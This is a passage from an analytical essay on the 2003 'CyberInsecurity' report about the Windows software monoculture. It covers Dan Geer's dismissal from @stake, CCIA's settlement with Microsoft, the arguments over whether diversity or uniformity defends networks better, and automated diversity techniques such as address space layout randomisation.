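Chris Wysopal, @stake's director of research, told Computerworld that the company accepted the report's main premise, that varied technology is less risky than uniform technology, but disagreed with many of its conclusions and found it "a bit one-sided". He told Fisher that flaws in TCP/IP, the set of rules by which computers on the internet exchange data, affect every connected machine, "but we didn't rip out TCP/IP". He has a fair point that people sometimes accept a shared weakness because the shared technology is so useful. However,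 the comparison doesn't fully apply to Windows, because computers need common rules to communicate but can follow those rules while running different operating systems.

Geer said the dismissal surprised him. *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003) quotes him as saying that his job was to be "out in front", and reports that he said he had made equally sharp remarks in speeches and papers throughout his time at @stake. By December he had conceded part of the company's case. He told Messmer (2003), in *Oh Dan Geer, where art thou?*, that he had not exactly briefed @stake on what he would say about Microsoft, and had gone straight to CCIA for help in reaching the press. He also told her, "I was fired for saying the emperor is naked." The two accounts are compatible, because an executive who criticises a client through the client's political opponents, without warning his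 employer, gives that employer a reason to fire him even if the criticism is correct.

### Microsoft's denial and the suspicion of pressure

Microsoft denied any part in the dismissal, and @stake denied that Microsoft had asked for it. Nobody produced a message or witness to contradict them. Geer told Fisher that Microsoft's role would be "forever impossible to ascertain", and that a sufficiently powerful company does not need to make a phone call. Bruce Schneier, Geer's co-author and a member of @stake's advisory board, made the same point, saying "The best influence is subtle" (Fisher, 2003, *Firing Spurs Unease*).

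No evidence could count against this theory, since it fits equally well whether or not there was a phone call. There is some support for the more modest claim that @stake fired Geer because Microsoft was a customer, which could be true even if Microsoft did nothing. The anonymous official's remark about respect for clients comes close to admitting it.

The publisher of two magazines for corporate technology and security chiefs was also cautious. CCIA tried to pay for an announcement about the report to 140,000 subscribers, but the publisher refused, telling CCIA that the material was too sensitive. A spokeswoman told Bridis that it seemed "a little one-sided". Mark (2003) notes in *Fired or Resigned?* that Microsoft advertised heavily with one of the magazines.

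Geer also said that he had asked nine academics to sign the paper and that all of them had found it "too hot" because they feared for their research money. At least one of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, remembered it differently. He read drafts but told Fisher that he had other reasons for not signing. Rubin was then an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft, so he was presumably not afraid of offending the company. Even so, the firing appalled him, and he thought there should be "a huge outcry".

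Six months after Geer's dismissal, RCPmag's *Fired Security Researcher Resurfaces* (2004) described him as a hero of sorts among security specialists. By then he was working for Verdasys, a start-up that sold software for monitoring how employees use files. In his 2005 column, Geer compared the paper to a payload and CCIA to the rocket, and wrote that @stake had turned up at the last second "with a solid fuel booster already lit". He was probably right that the dismissal drew more attention to the paper. Will Rodger, CCIA's director of public policy, conceded to Weisman that nothing Geer said was "particularly radical", and a familiar argument from a trade group would normally have had a few days of coverage in the computer press.

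The dismissal is not evidence for or against the argument that one attack could disable most computers, because companies fire people for true statements as well as false ones. Some observers at the time judged the argument and the firing separately. Jim Hurley of the research firm Aberdeen Group told Weisman that the biological model behind the paper was "a crock of garbage", and blamed poor controls over who may do what within a system. He still thought the firing suggested that @stake could be bought. Benlog's *AtStake Fires Dan Geer, Loses All Claim to Objectivity* (2003) drew a similar conclusion about the firm.

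If some academics kept quiet to protect their funding, the scarcity of university names on the paper should not count against it. Much of the paper's fame came from Geer's firing, so its fame is weak evidence that its argument was right.

### CCIA's interest and its settlement with Microsoft

Microsoft's allies said its competitors were using the report against it. Jim Prendergast of Americans for Technology Leadership, a lobby group, accused CCIA of exploiting security fears in its campaign against Microsoft. The Computing Technology Industry Association called the report "fundamentally flawed", saying it blamed software when the underlying cause was human behaviour. Microsoft belonged to both groups and had helped to found Americans for Technology Leadership.

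The complaint about CCIA still had substance, since two of its members, Sun Microsystems and Oracle, competed directly with Microsoft. It is less clear whether CCIA, which published the report, also paid for it. Bridis writes that it did. Geer told Computerworld, before his dismissal became public, that the paper was a "personal initiative" and that neither CCIA nor anyone else had funded it. Ed Black, CCIA's president, said that the authors wrote it on their own and approached his group because it could publicise the report in Washington. The denials seem the better evidence, because Bridis gives neither a sum nor a source.

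CCIA wanted the report's conclusion. In August 2003, a month before the report, it had written to the Department of Homeland Security to object to a large purchase of Microsoft software, according to a news story circulated on the Information Security News mailing list. A group with that interest will promote a paper that attacks Microsoft and ignore an equally good one that defends it. CCIA's choice of what to promote affected which arguments the public heard, but it could make that choice without influencing what the seven authors wrote. Chris Belthoff, an analyst at the antivirus company Sophos, told Datamation that the authors had a legitimate axe to grind. Dan Woolley of Computer Associates, a company that worked closely with Microsoft, called the charges "bull", but granted that an attacker who hit the right thing in Microsoft's software could bring down many machines fast.

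On 8 November 2004, CCIA and Microsoft jointly announced an end to their dispute (Microsoft, 2004). Microsoft agreed to join CCIA, compensate it for some legal costs and fund new policy work. CCIA agreed not to take its challenge to the American antitrust settlement to the Supreme Court. It also withdrew a complaint about Windows XP from the European Commission and stopped supporting the Commission in Microsoft's appeal against a separate ruling.

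The two sides kept the sums confidential, but The Register (2004), citing documents obtained by the *Financial Times*, reported that Microsoft paid $19.75 million, of which $9.75 million went to Black personally. IT World Canada's *Microsoft paid CCIA official* adds that CCIA's board had approved the deal and that Microsoft would not comment. Three years earlier, Black had called Microsoft's behaviour "consistently, constantly illegal". He now said that he and CCIA could not "recant" what they had said about the company but had other priorities.

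The trade group dropped its case for money, almost half of which went to its president, so its decision to settle is weak evidence about the merits of that case. The settlement also gives no reason to think that anyone had paid the seven authors to take their position. They were not parties to it, and Geer and Schneier kept making the same argument for years afterwards.

### Questions in the House of Representatives

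According to the official transcript, the House Committee on Government Reform's *The IT Roadmap* (2004), House members questioned the Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer about monoculture on 8 October 2003, two weeks after the report. The subcommittee hearing was about the department's plan for its computer systems. The department had just absorbed 22 agencies, inheriting more than 300 programs for back-office work such as payroll and purchasing, and wanted fewer kinds of system. Geer later wrote that members were "grilling" the officer on the floor of the House ten days after publication, but the exchange was milder than that.

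Adam Putnam, the subcommittee's chairman, said he understood that 90 percent of the federal government ran the same operating system. He raised the idea "of monoculture, of a particular vulnerability that wipes out the entire enterprise", and asked how to guard against it. Karen Evans, on her third day as head of information technology at the White House budget office, answered that it depended on managing how machines are set up and patching them on time. She had come from the Department of Energy, where a review of the past year's incidents found that prompt patching would have prevented them all. Putnam asked how fast patches reached local offices around the country, and she promised to come back with an answer.

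Her reply made sense for the worms of 2003, since Slammer and Blaster both used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, but it would not help against an attack that came before the patch.

When Putnam pressed the point, Steven Cooper, the Homeland Security official Geer had in mind, said that about 80 percent of the desktop systems the department inherited came from one vendor and that the cost of changing "would have been prohibitive". If he meant 80 percent of the machines, the 50 percent cap in the 2003 report would have forced the department to replace three in every eight of that vendor's computers.

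Cooper did encourage a mixture of systems for the programs that carried out the department's main missions, and he expected to make more use of Unix and Linux there. This kind of diversification is cheaper than the report's but weaker. A Windows worm would leave the Linux servers running, but employees whose desktops had failed might be unable to reach them.

He also said that the department had told the vendor, "this particular company that none of us are naming", to make its products more secure. Putnam agreed that the government's buying power gave it leverage, but he had also recently written to its purchasing agency to demand more standardisation. He said that deciding when security should outweigh the savings was "an art and not a science".

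### The Homeland Security contract and the research grant

Geer complained in 2005 that the questioning had not dissuaded Cooper from "ending up with 200,000+ desktops, all Microsoft". The department had chosen Microsoft before the report existed. In July 2003, by Mark's account, it signed a five-year, $90 million Windows contract for its 140,000 employees. Geer's larger number may reflect later growth, or a count of machines instead of people. At the October hearing, Cooper put the workforce at 190,000.

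After Blaster and Sobig.F struck in August, outside experts questioned the deal. *Worms Spur Call for Diversity* (Carlson, 2003) reports that the department remained committed to Microsoft for every workstation and server. Cooper's plan a month later to use more Unix and Linux conflicts with that commitment, so either the department had moved slightly towards diversity or its spokeswoman had overstated the original policy. Nothing changed on desktops, at least, and three years after the report *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (eWeek, 2006) still described the department as "a Windows shop".

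The other official step that Geer often mentioned was a $750,000 National Science Foundation grant to Mike Reiter's group at Carnegie Mellon University and Stephanie Forrest's at the University of New Mexico to study diversity as a defence against computer attacks. Geer told Messmer that it was a multi-million-dollar award to Reiter, made three weeks after Geer was fired. In 2005 he gave the right amount but still presented the grant as a result of the report. In 2006 he told eWeek that the idea had gone "from something you can get fired for to a research priority" in under three years.

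The study was proposed and funded before the report came out. The agency announced the grant in November 2003, but the two universities had proposed the study almost a year earlier, according to OODA Loop's *U.S. funds study of tech monocultures*. The grant record for Forrest's $250,000 share, the National Science Foundation's *Automated and Adaptive Diversity for Improving Computer System Security* (2003), gives a budget start date of 15 August, nearly six weeks before the report. One part of the government was therefore already funding research into the dangers of uniform software while another was standardising on Windows.

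The project did not examine the report's remedy of buying from several companies. In Newswise's *Taking Cues from Mother Nature to Foil Cyber Attacks*, the researchers explain that they planned to vary each copy of a program automatically because having independent teams write several versions is slow and expensive. Dawn Song of Carnegie Mellon said this might not make any single computer harder to attack, but should make the population of computers as a whole more resilient.

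## The case that uniform systems are easier to defend

The most common objection to the remedies in *CyberInsecurity* was that they would cost too much. Some critics did not discuss the remedies because they denied that a monoculture existed.

### Differences between one Windows machine and the next

Marcus Ranum, who had designed some of the first commercial firewalls (barriers that block unwanted network traffic), made the denial most forcefully in an essay called *Monoculture Hype*. "My system isn't just Windows," he wrote, in a passage Geer quoted when debating Microsoft's Scott Charney in June 2004. Its security also depended on its patches, default settings, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software, all of which varied from machine to machine. Ranum thought a monoculture would be dangerous only if every computer matched in all these respects, and that this would never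 happen. The following March, Ranum (2005) told a mailing list that the whole concept was, "at this time, ridiculous".

The Blaster worm gives this argument some support. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003) pointed out that organisations with a firewall on each computer, as well as one at the edge of the network, came through Blaster fairly well. Those that had installed the patch were not vulnerable to the flaw it exploited.

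Geer answered that Ranum was treating a monoculture as a set of identical machines. By Geer's definition, a monoculture needs only "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", which people may not recognise until they have crossed it. Differences between machines matter only if they would stop a particular attack. Blaster can infect two Windows machines with different browsers and settings if both have the flaw it exploits and nothing blocks its access to them.

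Different patch levels help only after someone has found the flaw and the maker has fixed it. Before that, every copy of the affected version is vulnerable, however careful its owner. Antivirus programs of the time had a similar limit, since they mostly recognised hostile code that someone had already caught. Geer concluded that anyone who chooses a monoculture is betting against unknown vulnerabilities, because those are always the most widely shared. He suspected that national laboratories already had a stock of them. When some Windows 2000 source code leaked in February 2004, people found vulnerabilities within a week, and he reasoned that the laboratories must have found them long before. His guess was plausible, but he had no direct evidence for it.

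Firewalls and cautious settings are more useful here, because they can block attacks that nobody has seen before. Ranum's argument therefore still partly holds for unknown flaws. But protective software has flaws too. The Witty worm of March 2004 entered computers through a flaw in a firewall product, less than 48 hours after that flaw became public. Geer added that worms can remove the differences between machines. A worm with ten ways in may enter ten differently configured computers and leave the same back door in each.

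Geer was less clear about where his threshold lies. At the debate he put it at 50 percent or possibly 43, according to an audience member's notes in *USENIX '04* (cdevers 2004). Geer later wrote that the lower figure comes from work by Sean Gorman of George Mason University. But that figure is a platform's share of all the computers that communicate, whereas Geer's definition concerns the share with the same vulnerability. If Windows runs on 94 percent of computers and a flaw is exposed on a third of those, it affects only 31 percent of all computers. In that case, the differences Ranum described would have brought the population below the threshold.

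Neither number can hold for every worm. A worm keeps spreading as long as each infected machine infects more than one other before somebody cleans or unplugs it. Slammer tried addresses at random. With about 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, it needed some 57,000 tries per victim, but it sent packets so fast that this took only seconds. A worm that managed 1,000 tries before somebody cleaned its host would die out unless at least one address in 1,000 led to a vulnerable machine. Variety in patches and settings can therefore stop a slow worm while barely hindering a fast one.

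RedMonk, much like Chris Wysopal of @stake, objected that everyone also shares protocols, and nobody proposes getting rid of them. Geer replied that different programs can follow the same protocol, though he granted that attackers had recently exploited flaws connected with SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. He blamed a data format so complicated that almost everyone used one company's code to handle it, which made that code the monoculture. In an October 2003 mailing-list post, Bill Sommerfeld agreed that shared code is more dangerous than a shared protocol, since most exploitable problems come from coding mistakes. But he warned against adding protocols, because each new one leaves programmers less time to get the others right.

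Aucsmith, of Microsoft, used Geer's biological analogy to argue against him. He wrote that living things have different defences but share the basic chemistry that gives them energy, because it is the most efficient way to get it. Computers likewise have varied firewalls and antivirus programs on top of standard interfaces. Geer cited the same chemistry in the debate but drew a different lesson. The genes for it are the best protected that organisms have, and he expected any infrastructure that works to be equally spare, with no unneeded connections, a description few people would have applied to Windows.

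### What variety costs

At the debate, Charney gave a real example of the airline that Aucsmith had described in general terms. Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots could fly any of its planes and any mechanic could repair them. Charney admitted that grounding the 737 would ground the whole airline, but said that Southwest accepted this risk for the savings (Krazit 2004, *Usenix*). A company that buys from a single software maker likewise finds it easier to install patches and spends less on training.

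Something like Charney's grounding happened in March 2019, when regulators grounded one version of the 737, the MAX, after two crashes. Southwest kept flying its older 737s, which supports Ranum's view that products with the same name can differ in ways that matter. The episode also shows why Southwest could risk relying on the 737, since passengers could switch to airlines with other planes if it were grounded.

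People who agreed that using different systems costs more disagreed about how much more. A month before the 2003 report, Cowan (2003), chief scientist of the security company Immunix, argued on the Bugtraq mailing list that defending one resource with two different systems costs more than twice as much as using one, because the defender must also keep them consistent and deal with incompatibilities. He thought the attacker needs less than twice the effort, because the two systems will share some mistakes. Schneier thought in 2010 that a mixture would cost less than double, since some of the expertise overlaps. An administrator responsible for 2,000 servers, commenting on his blog post, estimated that it would cost triple or more. None of the three supported their estimates with financial accounts.

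Running several operating systems also adds security work. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* covers a research note by Michael Gartenberg of Jupiter Research, who said that a company with several systems takes on the security problems of all of them. He noted that 16 of the 29 advisories CERT had issued in the previous year involved Linux or other open-source products. A Windows company that added Linux would have had more warnings to read and more patches to install. Gartenberg did approve of a second system when a company needed it for its work, such as Macs for a particular task. RedMonk also complained about the extra vulnerabilities, but conceded that a mixture might make a company less susceptible to a "tsunami style failure".

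Whether that protection is worth the money depends on how a company's losses grow with the number of computers disabled. Suppose each platform has a 2 percent chance per year of an attack that disables every computer running it. A company with 1,000 computers on one platform loses an average of 20 a year. If it splits them equally between two platforms, it suffers attacks twice as often, but each disables only 500, so the average is still 20. If the attacks are independent, the chance of losing all 1,000 in a year falls from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. The second platform is therefore a waste of money for a company that loses the same amount for each disabled computer, but it may be a bargain for one that could operate with half its computers and would collapse with none.

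Geer never disputed that diversity costs money. When Charney brought up the expense, Geer's prepared answer was "if you think security is expensive, try insecurity". Some of Schneier's readers replied more practically that a farmer can plant a single variety as long as the neighbours plant others. If half a country's companies ran one system and half another, each company could be uniform and keep its savings while the country avoided a total collapse. This answers much of the cost argument, because Aucsmith and Charney were describing costs inside a company. It leaves open who would volunteer for the less popular system, which has fewer programs and trained staff.

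### Concentrated expertise

Administrators who run only one system have more time to learn it. Schneier treated this as the main advantage of uniformity, writing that one operating system "locked down by experts" is far more secure than two set up by less expert people. Geer himself wrote in 2005 that a monoculture allows "strongly consistent risk management" because everything is alike. Once an expert finds the right setting, administrators can apply it to every machine.

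The administrator with 2,000 servers, who had looked after 30,000 in a previous job, wrote that he had never met anyone who could keep up with both Windows and Unix. In a mixed company, he said, one platform is managed well and attackers break into the other. A reader called Mike thought Schneier's comparison unfair because it gave experts to the uniform company and ordinary administrators to the mixed one. That is a good objection to the sentence as Schneier wrote it, but the argument still works if skilled people are scarce. Another reader said that the few who knew several platforms well were far outnumbered by people who were not expert in even one.

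Running two systems is harder for a small organisation than for a large one. A firm with one administrator would have to divide that person's attention, while a bank with 200 could assign 100 to each system and have experts in both. Most home computers had no administrator, and according to the 2003 report, the danger was growing fastest among home and office computers. On computers without an administrator, the software maker fills the expert's role by choosing the default settings for everyone.

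Uniformity also helps attackers to specialise. Geer told the USENIX audience that predators in a monoculture need to know only one target well, so they can succeed with less skill. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a monoculture also gives people more reason to attack, because the results are more spectacular. Uniformity is an advantage only if defenders' expertise grows faster than attackers', and neither side of the debate had measured whether it does.

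Geer also calculated how good the experts would have to be. He assumed that once one computer in a company is infected, the infection reaches the rest. If each of *y* computers has a chance *x* of being infected from outside, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. This reaches 50 percent when *x* is about 1 in 7,200 for a company with 5,000 computers, or 1 in 144,000 for one with 100,000. The experts must keep the risk to each machine this low just to have an even chance of avoiding a general infection. The calculation is correct, but Ranum denied the assumption behind it. Experts can stop an infection from reaching every computer, even if the computers are identical, by dividing the network into sections with firewalls between them.

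### Two platforms, ten or millions

Even buyers who accepted the cost of variety could not have bought much of it. Bradner (2004), in *Just how is this news?*, a column for *Network World*, called the warnings about monoculture, some of them his own, "accurate but irrelevant". He agreed that if an organisation ran operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, a new flaw would put only about a tenth of its machines at risk. But he could think of no more than three candidates for personal computers, and he didn't expect enough companies to abandon Microsoft to make a difference. If they did, the alternative would become a more attractive target. As a Mac user, he rather hoped that Apple would stop at 15 to 20 percent of the market, enough to keep it in business without attracting too many attackers.

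Ranum (2005), in *who needs an enemy when you can divide and conquer yourself?*, blamed the shortage on the companies that sold Unix, which had fought over "nitpicking details" while Microsoft offered the same experience on every kind of hardware. He was making a point about business rather than security, but it suggests that variety among the alternatives had helped to create the monoculture, because customers and programmers didn't want to deal with a dozen slightly different systems.

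Charney went further than Bradner and argued that having two platforms would achieve almost nothing, because an attacker could write a worm that worked on both or release two worms at once. Slammer had disrupted the internet after infecting less than 0.2 percent of its machines. If so few machines can do so much harm, he said in eWEEK's report of the debate, "we'd have to diversify operating systems not into two but into millions".

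Charney's number is too high even on his own reasoning. If no single flaw is to affect more than 0.2 percent of machines, 500 equally common systems with no flaws in common would be enough. That is still far more than the three available, so correcting his number does not save the 2003 proposal. But his argument covers only one kind of harm. Slammer did its damage by flooding the network, and a flood from a few machines can inconvenience everybody. A worm that erased hard disks would harm only the computers it entered, so if two platforms were equally common, a worm that could infect only one of them would spare half of all computers.

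Ed Felten discussed this with a reader below his account of the evening, CITP's *Monoculture Debate*. The reader imagined a market divided equally among Windows, Macintosh and Linux, where a serious hole in any one system would be enough to bring down the network, so attackers would have three chances to find one. Felten agreed that modest diversity might make floods that bring down the network more likely, but he thought it would probably make people a bit safer from attacks that wipe disks. Both effects seemed secondary to him because none of the available systems was anywhere near secure enough.

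Against attacks that destroy data, adding a second platform helps more than adding any later one. It cuts the worst loss from all the computers to half, while a third platform cuts it only from half to a third. Nick P, a commenter on Schneier's post, wrote that he had seen plenty of systems survive attacks on unknown flaws because the attackers could break only one of two popular platforms. He recommended interchangeable pairs of products, such as Linux and NetBSD or two different web servers, mainly for the systems with the highest risk or value, to keep the cost down.

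### The debate at USENIX

Geer and Charney met in Boston on 30 June 2004, at the annual technical conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Geer was a former president of the association, and many in the audience had laptops running Linux. A former colleague of Charney's called his appearance "throwing the lion to the Christians". The moderator, Avi Rubin, was one of the academics who had not signed the 2003 paper. Asked to state their positions in a sentence, Geer said that monoculture endangers security, and Charney said that the remedy Geer and his allies proposed would do little, if anything, to make people safer.

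Both positions can be true, and Felten raised his hand for both before and after the debate. James Whittaker (2003) had taken a similar view the previous year in *No clear answers on monoculture issues*. He wrote that the world obviously had to prevent one attack from being able to compromise every machine, but that it was naive to treat monoculture as the main cause and its destruction as the cure. Most of the audience sided with Geer at the start of the debate, and a smaller but clear majority did at the end. Felten attributed the shift to Charney's courtroom skill and to arguments that some of the audience were hearing for the first time. The small shift towards Charney is more interesting than the majority for Geer, because an audience full of Linux users was always likely to prefer Geer.

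Charney, formerly the Justice Department's chief computer crime prosecutor, sorted attacks by whether they steal information, alter it, or disable systems. Thieves want to stay hidden so they can keep stealing, and he mentioned a case in which a 75-cent accounting error led to the discovery of a Soviet spy ring. He thought monoculture was not really the problem in the first two kinds of attack. That seems wrong for spies with a secret exploit, who can use it in every office that runs the same software, though a mixture of systems would still leave some of those offices open to them. Geer added that the constant amateur attacks on Windows helped professionals go unnoticed.

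Perry Metzger, one of the seven who wrote the 2003 paper, asked Charney from the floor whether he would really claim that having only Windows machines made anything safer from worms. By cdevers' account, Charney did not make that claim, but replied that old, unpatched copies of Windows were bad and that customers should work out where diversity would help them most. Geer later wrote below Felten's post that Charney had in effect accepted the danger and changed the subject to the remedy. He also complained that the format gave the speakers no chance to question each other. This is mostly fair, but Charney had not conceded everything. According to the USENIX *conference reports* (2004), he also said that there wasn't really a monoculture, because Windows systems differ.

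An objection from a Google engineer was harder for Geer to answer. Geer had argued that some people would always fail to patch, and that companies with other systems would be safe from the resulting attacks. "I don't care what you get. I just don't want it," he said. The engineer replied that Google's mixture of platforms hadn't helped, because an attack by Windows machines elsewhere could swamp its Unix servers and use up their bandwidth. Geer suggested limiting how much traffic a machine can send, which would be a sensible defence but would work just as well in a monoculture.

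Someone told Charney that Internet Explorer was the most dangerous piece of software ever written, which drew applause and a smile from him. Ranum asked why Geer had picked on Microsoft when nearly everyone also used Intel's instruction set and the same browser, and whether this was just another anti-Microsoft rant. Geer said his data supported the choice. Ranum's question was reasonable, since Geer had told InternetNews the previous autumn that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad".

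Rubin asked how to get more diversity from a handful of operating systems, and Geer suggested using spare computing power to give every machine a different instruction set. Charney said in closing that the solution Geer wanted was 50 to 100 years away and that people needed security now. Felten expected real competition to solve the diversity problem, because buyers would move to rarer products to avoid attack. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion in February of that year that buyers are too eager for the popular product.

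### Schneier's revision in 2010

Schneier and Ranum revisited the subject in *Information Security* magazine in November 2010. *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons*, a response by the security research firm Securosis, suggests that Ranum had changed his mind very little. He now argued that people patch at different rates, that some systems are only loosely connected, and that comparisons with organisms are poor. He also observed that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for 15 years without bringing down the internet. Securosis agreed with his conclusion but attributed the internet's survival to recovery, since companies had become much better at restoring their systems than at protecting them. But restoring a few machines a week is much easier than restoring all of them at once.

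Schneier had moved a long way towards the critics. He listed three flaws in the analysis he had signed in 2003: it treated computers as if they were as uniform as potatoes, played down the cost of diversity, and overlooked how little diversity two operating systems or three router makers provide. South American potatoes, by contrast, come in hundreds of varieties, and in his view "two is little better than one". He added that a mixed network may even be less secure, because it is open to attacks on any of its parts.

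His evidence for the first flaw was the 2007 Storm worm. He wrote that it infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. He attributed the gap to differences in antivirus software, firewalls, patches and settings, and to how quickly people produced defences. He gave no source for either number. If they are right, Storm infected about 0.1 to 1 percent of the computers it could have.

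That is a low share, and other evidence also suggests that attackers controlled far fewer than half of the world's Windows machines. In his 2005 column, Geer estimated the share of PCs that attackers controlled at any one time, starting from a report that they captured 30,000 a day. He assumed that owners took 100 days to clean a machine and that there were 200 million PCs, and got 15 percent, which he thought felt high. The correct answer is 1.5 percent, because 30,000 times 100 is 3 million. Geer had used 300,000 instead of 30,000.

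Storm is still a poor test of whether differences between computers protect them. It spread mainly through emails that tempted people to open an attachment or follow a link, much as Sobig.F had. Many computers escaped because their owners never received the email or deleted it, and they would have escaped even if every computer had been identical. To show that variety protected computers, Schneier would have needed to know how many ran the malicious program and resisted it. Storm's operators also had no need to infect every computer, because they wanted a network of captured machines that they could use quietly.

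A small share of infected machines can still do a lot of harm. Even the low estimate of a million Storm infections is 13 times the number of machines Slammer infected when it disrupted flights and cash machines. Charney had used Slammer's tiny share to argue that diversity was useless, while Schneier used Storm's to argue that there was already plenty of it. The two arguments are hard to reconcile. If infecting 0.2 percent of machines can disrupt the internet, the variety that held Storm to 1 percent offered little protection against disruption, though it may have offered good protection against losing everything.

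The other two flaws hold up better. The 2003 paper did say little about cost, and there were very few operating systems to choose from. Schneier still concluded that monoculture is dangerous and diversity is important, but he thought investing in the survival of existing systems mattered even more. He compared lobsters, which lay thousands of eggs and ignore them, with birds, which lay a few and guard them, and thought computing was more like the birds. He also noted that a bird's chicks all differ slightly in their genes, so a new threat is less likely to kill the whole brood. The comparison therefore supports guarding one platform carefully only if its copies also differ a little.

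## One platform, with each copy varied automatically

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University had recommended something close to this at a workshop three years before Bruce Schneier's essay. (Schneider and Schneier are different people.) The US Air Force was restricting its purchases so that every new desktop would run virtually the same versions of Windows, email, browser and office software. Its chief information officer's staff wanted expert advice on the risks, and the workshop met in Virginia on 30 October 2007. The 18 speakers included a National Security Agency official, a Microsoft representative and Stephanie Forrest. In their account, published in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), Birman and Schneider advise the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture and use software to make each copy slightly different.

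### Bad settings, software flaws and misplaced trust

Birman and Schneider sort attacks by who made the mistake behind them. A configuration attack uses a bad setting left by an administrator or user, such as a shared folder without a password. A technology attack uses a flaw that the maker left in the software, such as the buffer overflow that Slammer exploited. A trust attack uses trust between machines that the network's designer misplaced, such as a server that obeys any computer in the same office.

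They believed that configuration attacks were the most common, because settings are hard to get right. If administrators set up 1,000 machines separately and get each one right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent, and an intruder may need only one misconfigured machine. In a monoculture, experts can copy one careful configuration to every machine, though this also copies any mistake in it.

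This is a better argument for standard settings than for a single platform. Birman and Schneider themselves accept "one or a small number" of approved configurations. An organisation could run Windows on half its desktops and Linux on the rest, and its experts would have to get two configurations right instead of one. That would cost more but keep most of the protection against bad settings.

Birman and Schneider expected that if bad settings disappeared, attackers would look for flaws in the software itself. A monoculture is most vulnerable to such attacks because every copy has the same flaws. They therefore proposed artificial diversity, which automatically varies each copy's internal details. It does nothing against trust attacks, which they thought a mixture of platforms would make easier. To address those, they wanted the Air Force to redesign its networks so that machines trust one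 another less.

The case for going ahead depends on configuration attacks being common, but the workshop had no figures on how common they were. Birman and Schneider admit this and suggest that the National Security Agency could check. They also warn that counting current attacks might mislead, because a foreign government has no reason to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works.

The worms of 2003 show that even counting attacks by type would be difficult. Slammer and Blaster were technology attacks, the kind a monoculture is supposed to make worse, yet a uniform network with Microsoft's patches installed would have resisted both. Uniformity may therefore help more than the classification suggests when a patch exists.

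Birman and Schneider attached conditions to their advice. They said the Air Force should move quickly from Windows XP to Windows Vista, because Vista varied the operating system's memory layout and XP did not. It should also press other software makers to vary their programs, monitor its networks for outbreaks, and pay for research, since neither the Defense Department nor Homeland Security had an unclassified programme on the subject. Without such steps, they wrote, the plan carried "a serious risk". They judged the plan on security alone, setting aside the savings in training and administration that critics of the 2003 report had emphasised.

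Birman and Schneider (2009) later put the conclusion more firmly in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. They wrote that the conventional view of monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable "oversimplifies and misleads", and called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". *IT Monoculture Security Risks and Defenses* (Lala and Schneider, 2009) introduced the magazine issue in which the article appeared, which also included two articles on ways to create the diversity.

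### Moving the target

A buffer overflow lets an attacker change the address a program jumps to next, but the attacker still has to know a useful address. Suppose a program uses a library, a shared collection of ready-made functions, that always loads at address 1,000,000, and a function that runs system commands starts 5,000 bytes into it. An exploit that supplies the address 1,005,000 will work on every computer that runs the program.

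Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes the operating system load the library in a different place on each computer, perhaps at 7,300,000 on one and 4,120,000 on another. The program still works, because the operating system gives it the library's address. The exploit still jumps to 1,005,000, where there is now either nothing or some unrelated code, and usually crashes the program. If the library can start in any of 65,536 places, an attacker who tries the exploit once on each of 65,536 computers can expect to take over one of them and crash the program on the rest.

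Instruction-set randomisation changes the code instead of its position. The system scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key and unscrambles each one just before running it. Instructions that an attacker injects were never scrambled, so unscrambling turns them into nonsense. Forrest helped develop a version that Barrantes and colleagues published in 2003. A year later, at the USENIX debate, Geer proposed that every machine have its own instruction set. At the workshop, Angelos Keromytis of Columbia University said that an attack on software varied in such ways typically stops after two to four instructions.

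Changing the encoding leaves a serious gap, however, which Shacham, Page and colleagues pointed out in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004). An attacker can reuse functions that the program already has, as in the library example. The system unscrambles those functions correctly, so the attack still works, though moving the library may stop it.

In 2006 Microsoft announced that Vista would include address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which varies where code and data sit in memory. eWeek reported that this would block most of the buffer overflow tricks behind about two-thirds of worm attacks. Vista at first randomised the operating system but not the applications that ran on it, so Birman and Schneider wanted the Air Force to press other software makers to randomise theirs. An administrator would notice little difference, since every desktop still ran the same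 Windows and took the same patches.

### Crashes in place of break-ins

Randomisation protects a program only with some probability. In a small experiment, *HAVE* (2026) tried a simple overflow exploit that always worked on a lightly protected program. With randomisation and related hardening, it failed in all 100 trials, though a true success rate of up to 3.7 percent is still compatible with that result. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) describes a proposal by Pucella and colleagues to think of such variation as a type check, which tests that a program uses each piece of data only in the way its kind allows. Unlike an ordinary type check, which catches the misuse every time, randomisation catches it only when the attacker guesses wrong.

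When the attacker guesses wrong, the program usually stops. Birman and Schneider warned that this turns attacks on secrets and data into outages, and that outages are unacceptable in combat and command systems. They added that the record a program leaves when it crashes might reveal the secret layout to the attacker.

Slammer gives a rough idea of how much this exchange would help. Without randomisation, an infected machine had to try about 57,000 random addresses to find each new victim. If every copy of Microsoft's database had used one of 65,536 layouts, and the worm had guessed a layout on each try, it would have needed about 3.7 billion tries per new infection, which would have taken a machine days instead of seconds. But the internet has only 4.3 billion such addresses, so by then the machine would have hit, and probably crashed, more than half of the vulnerable databases. The worm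 would have spread far more slowly, giving administrators days to respond, but a patient attacker could still have caused widespread outages from a single flaw.

Crashes at least alert defenders to an attack. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed using uniformity to spread such warnings. Many copies of one program would watch for attacks and alert the others when they detected one. A warning from one copy is useful to the rest because they share the flaw, even if their memory layouts differ. The same warning would help fewer machines in a network of unrelated programs.

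### How many places are enough?

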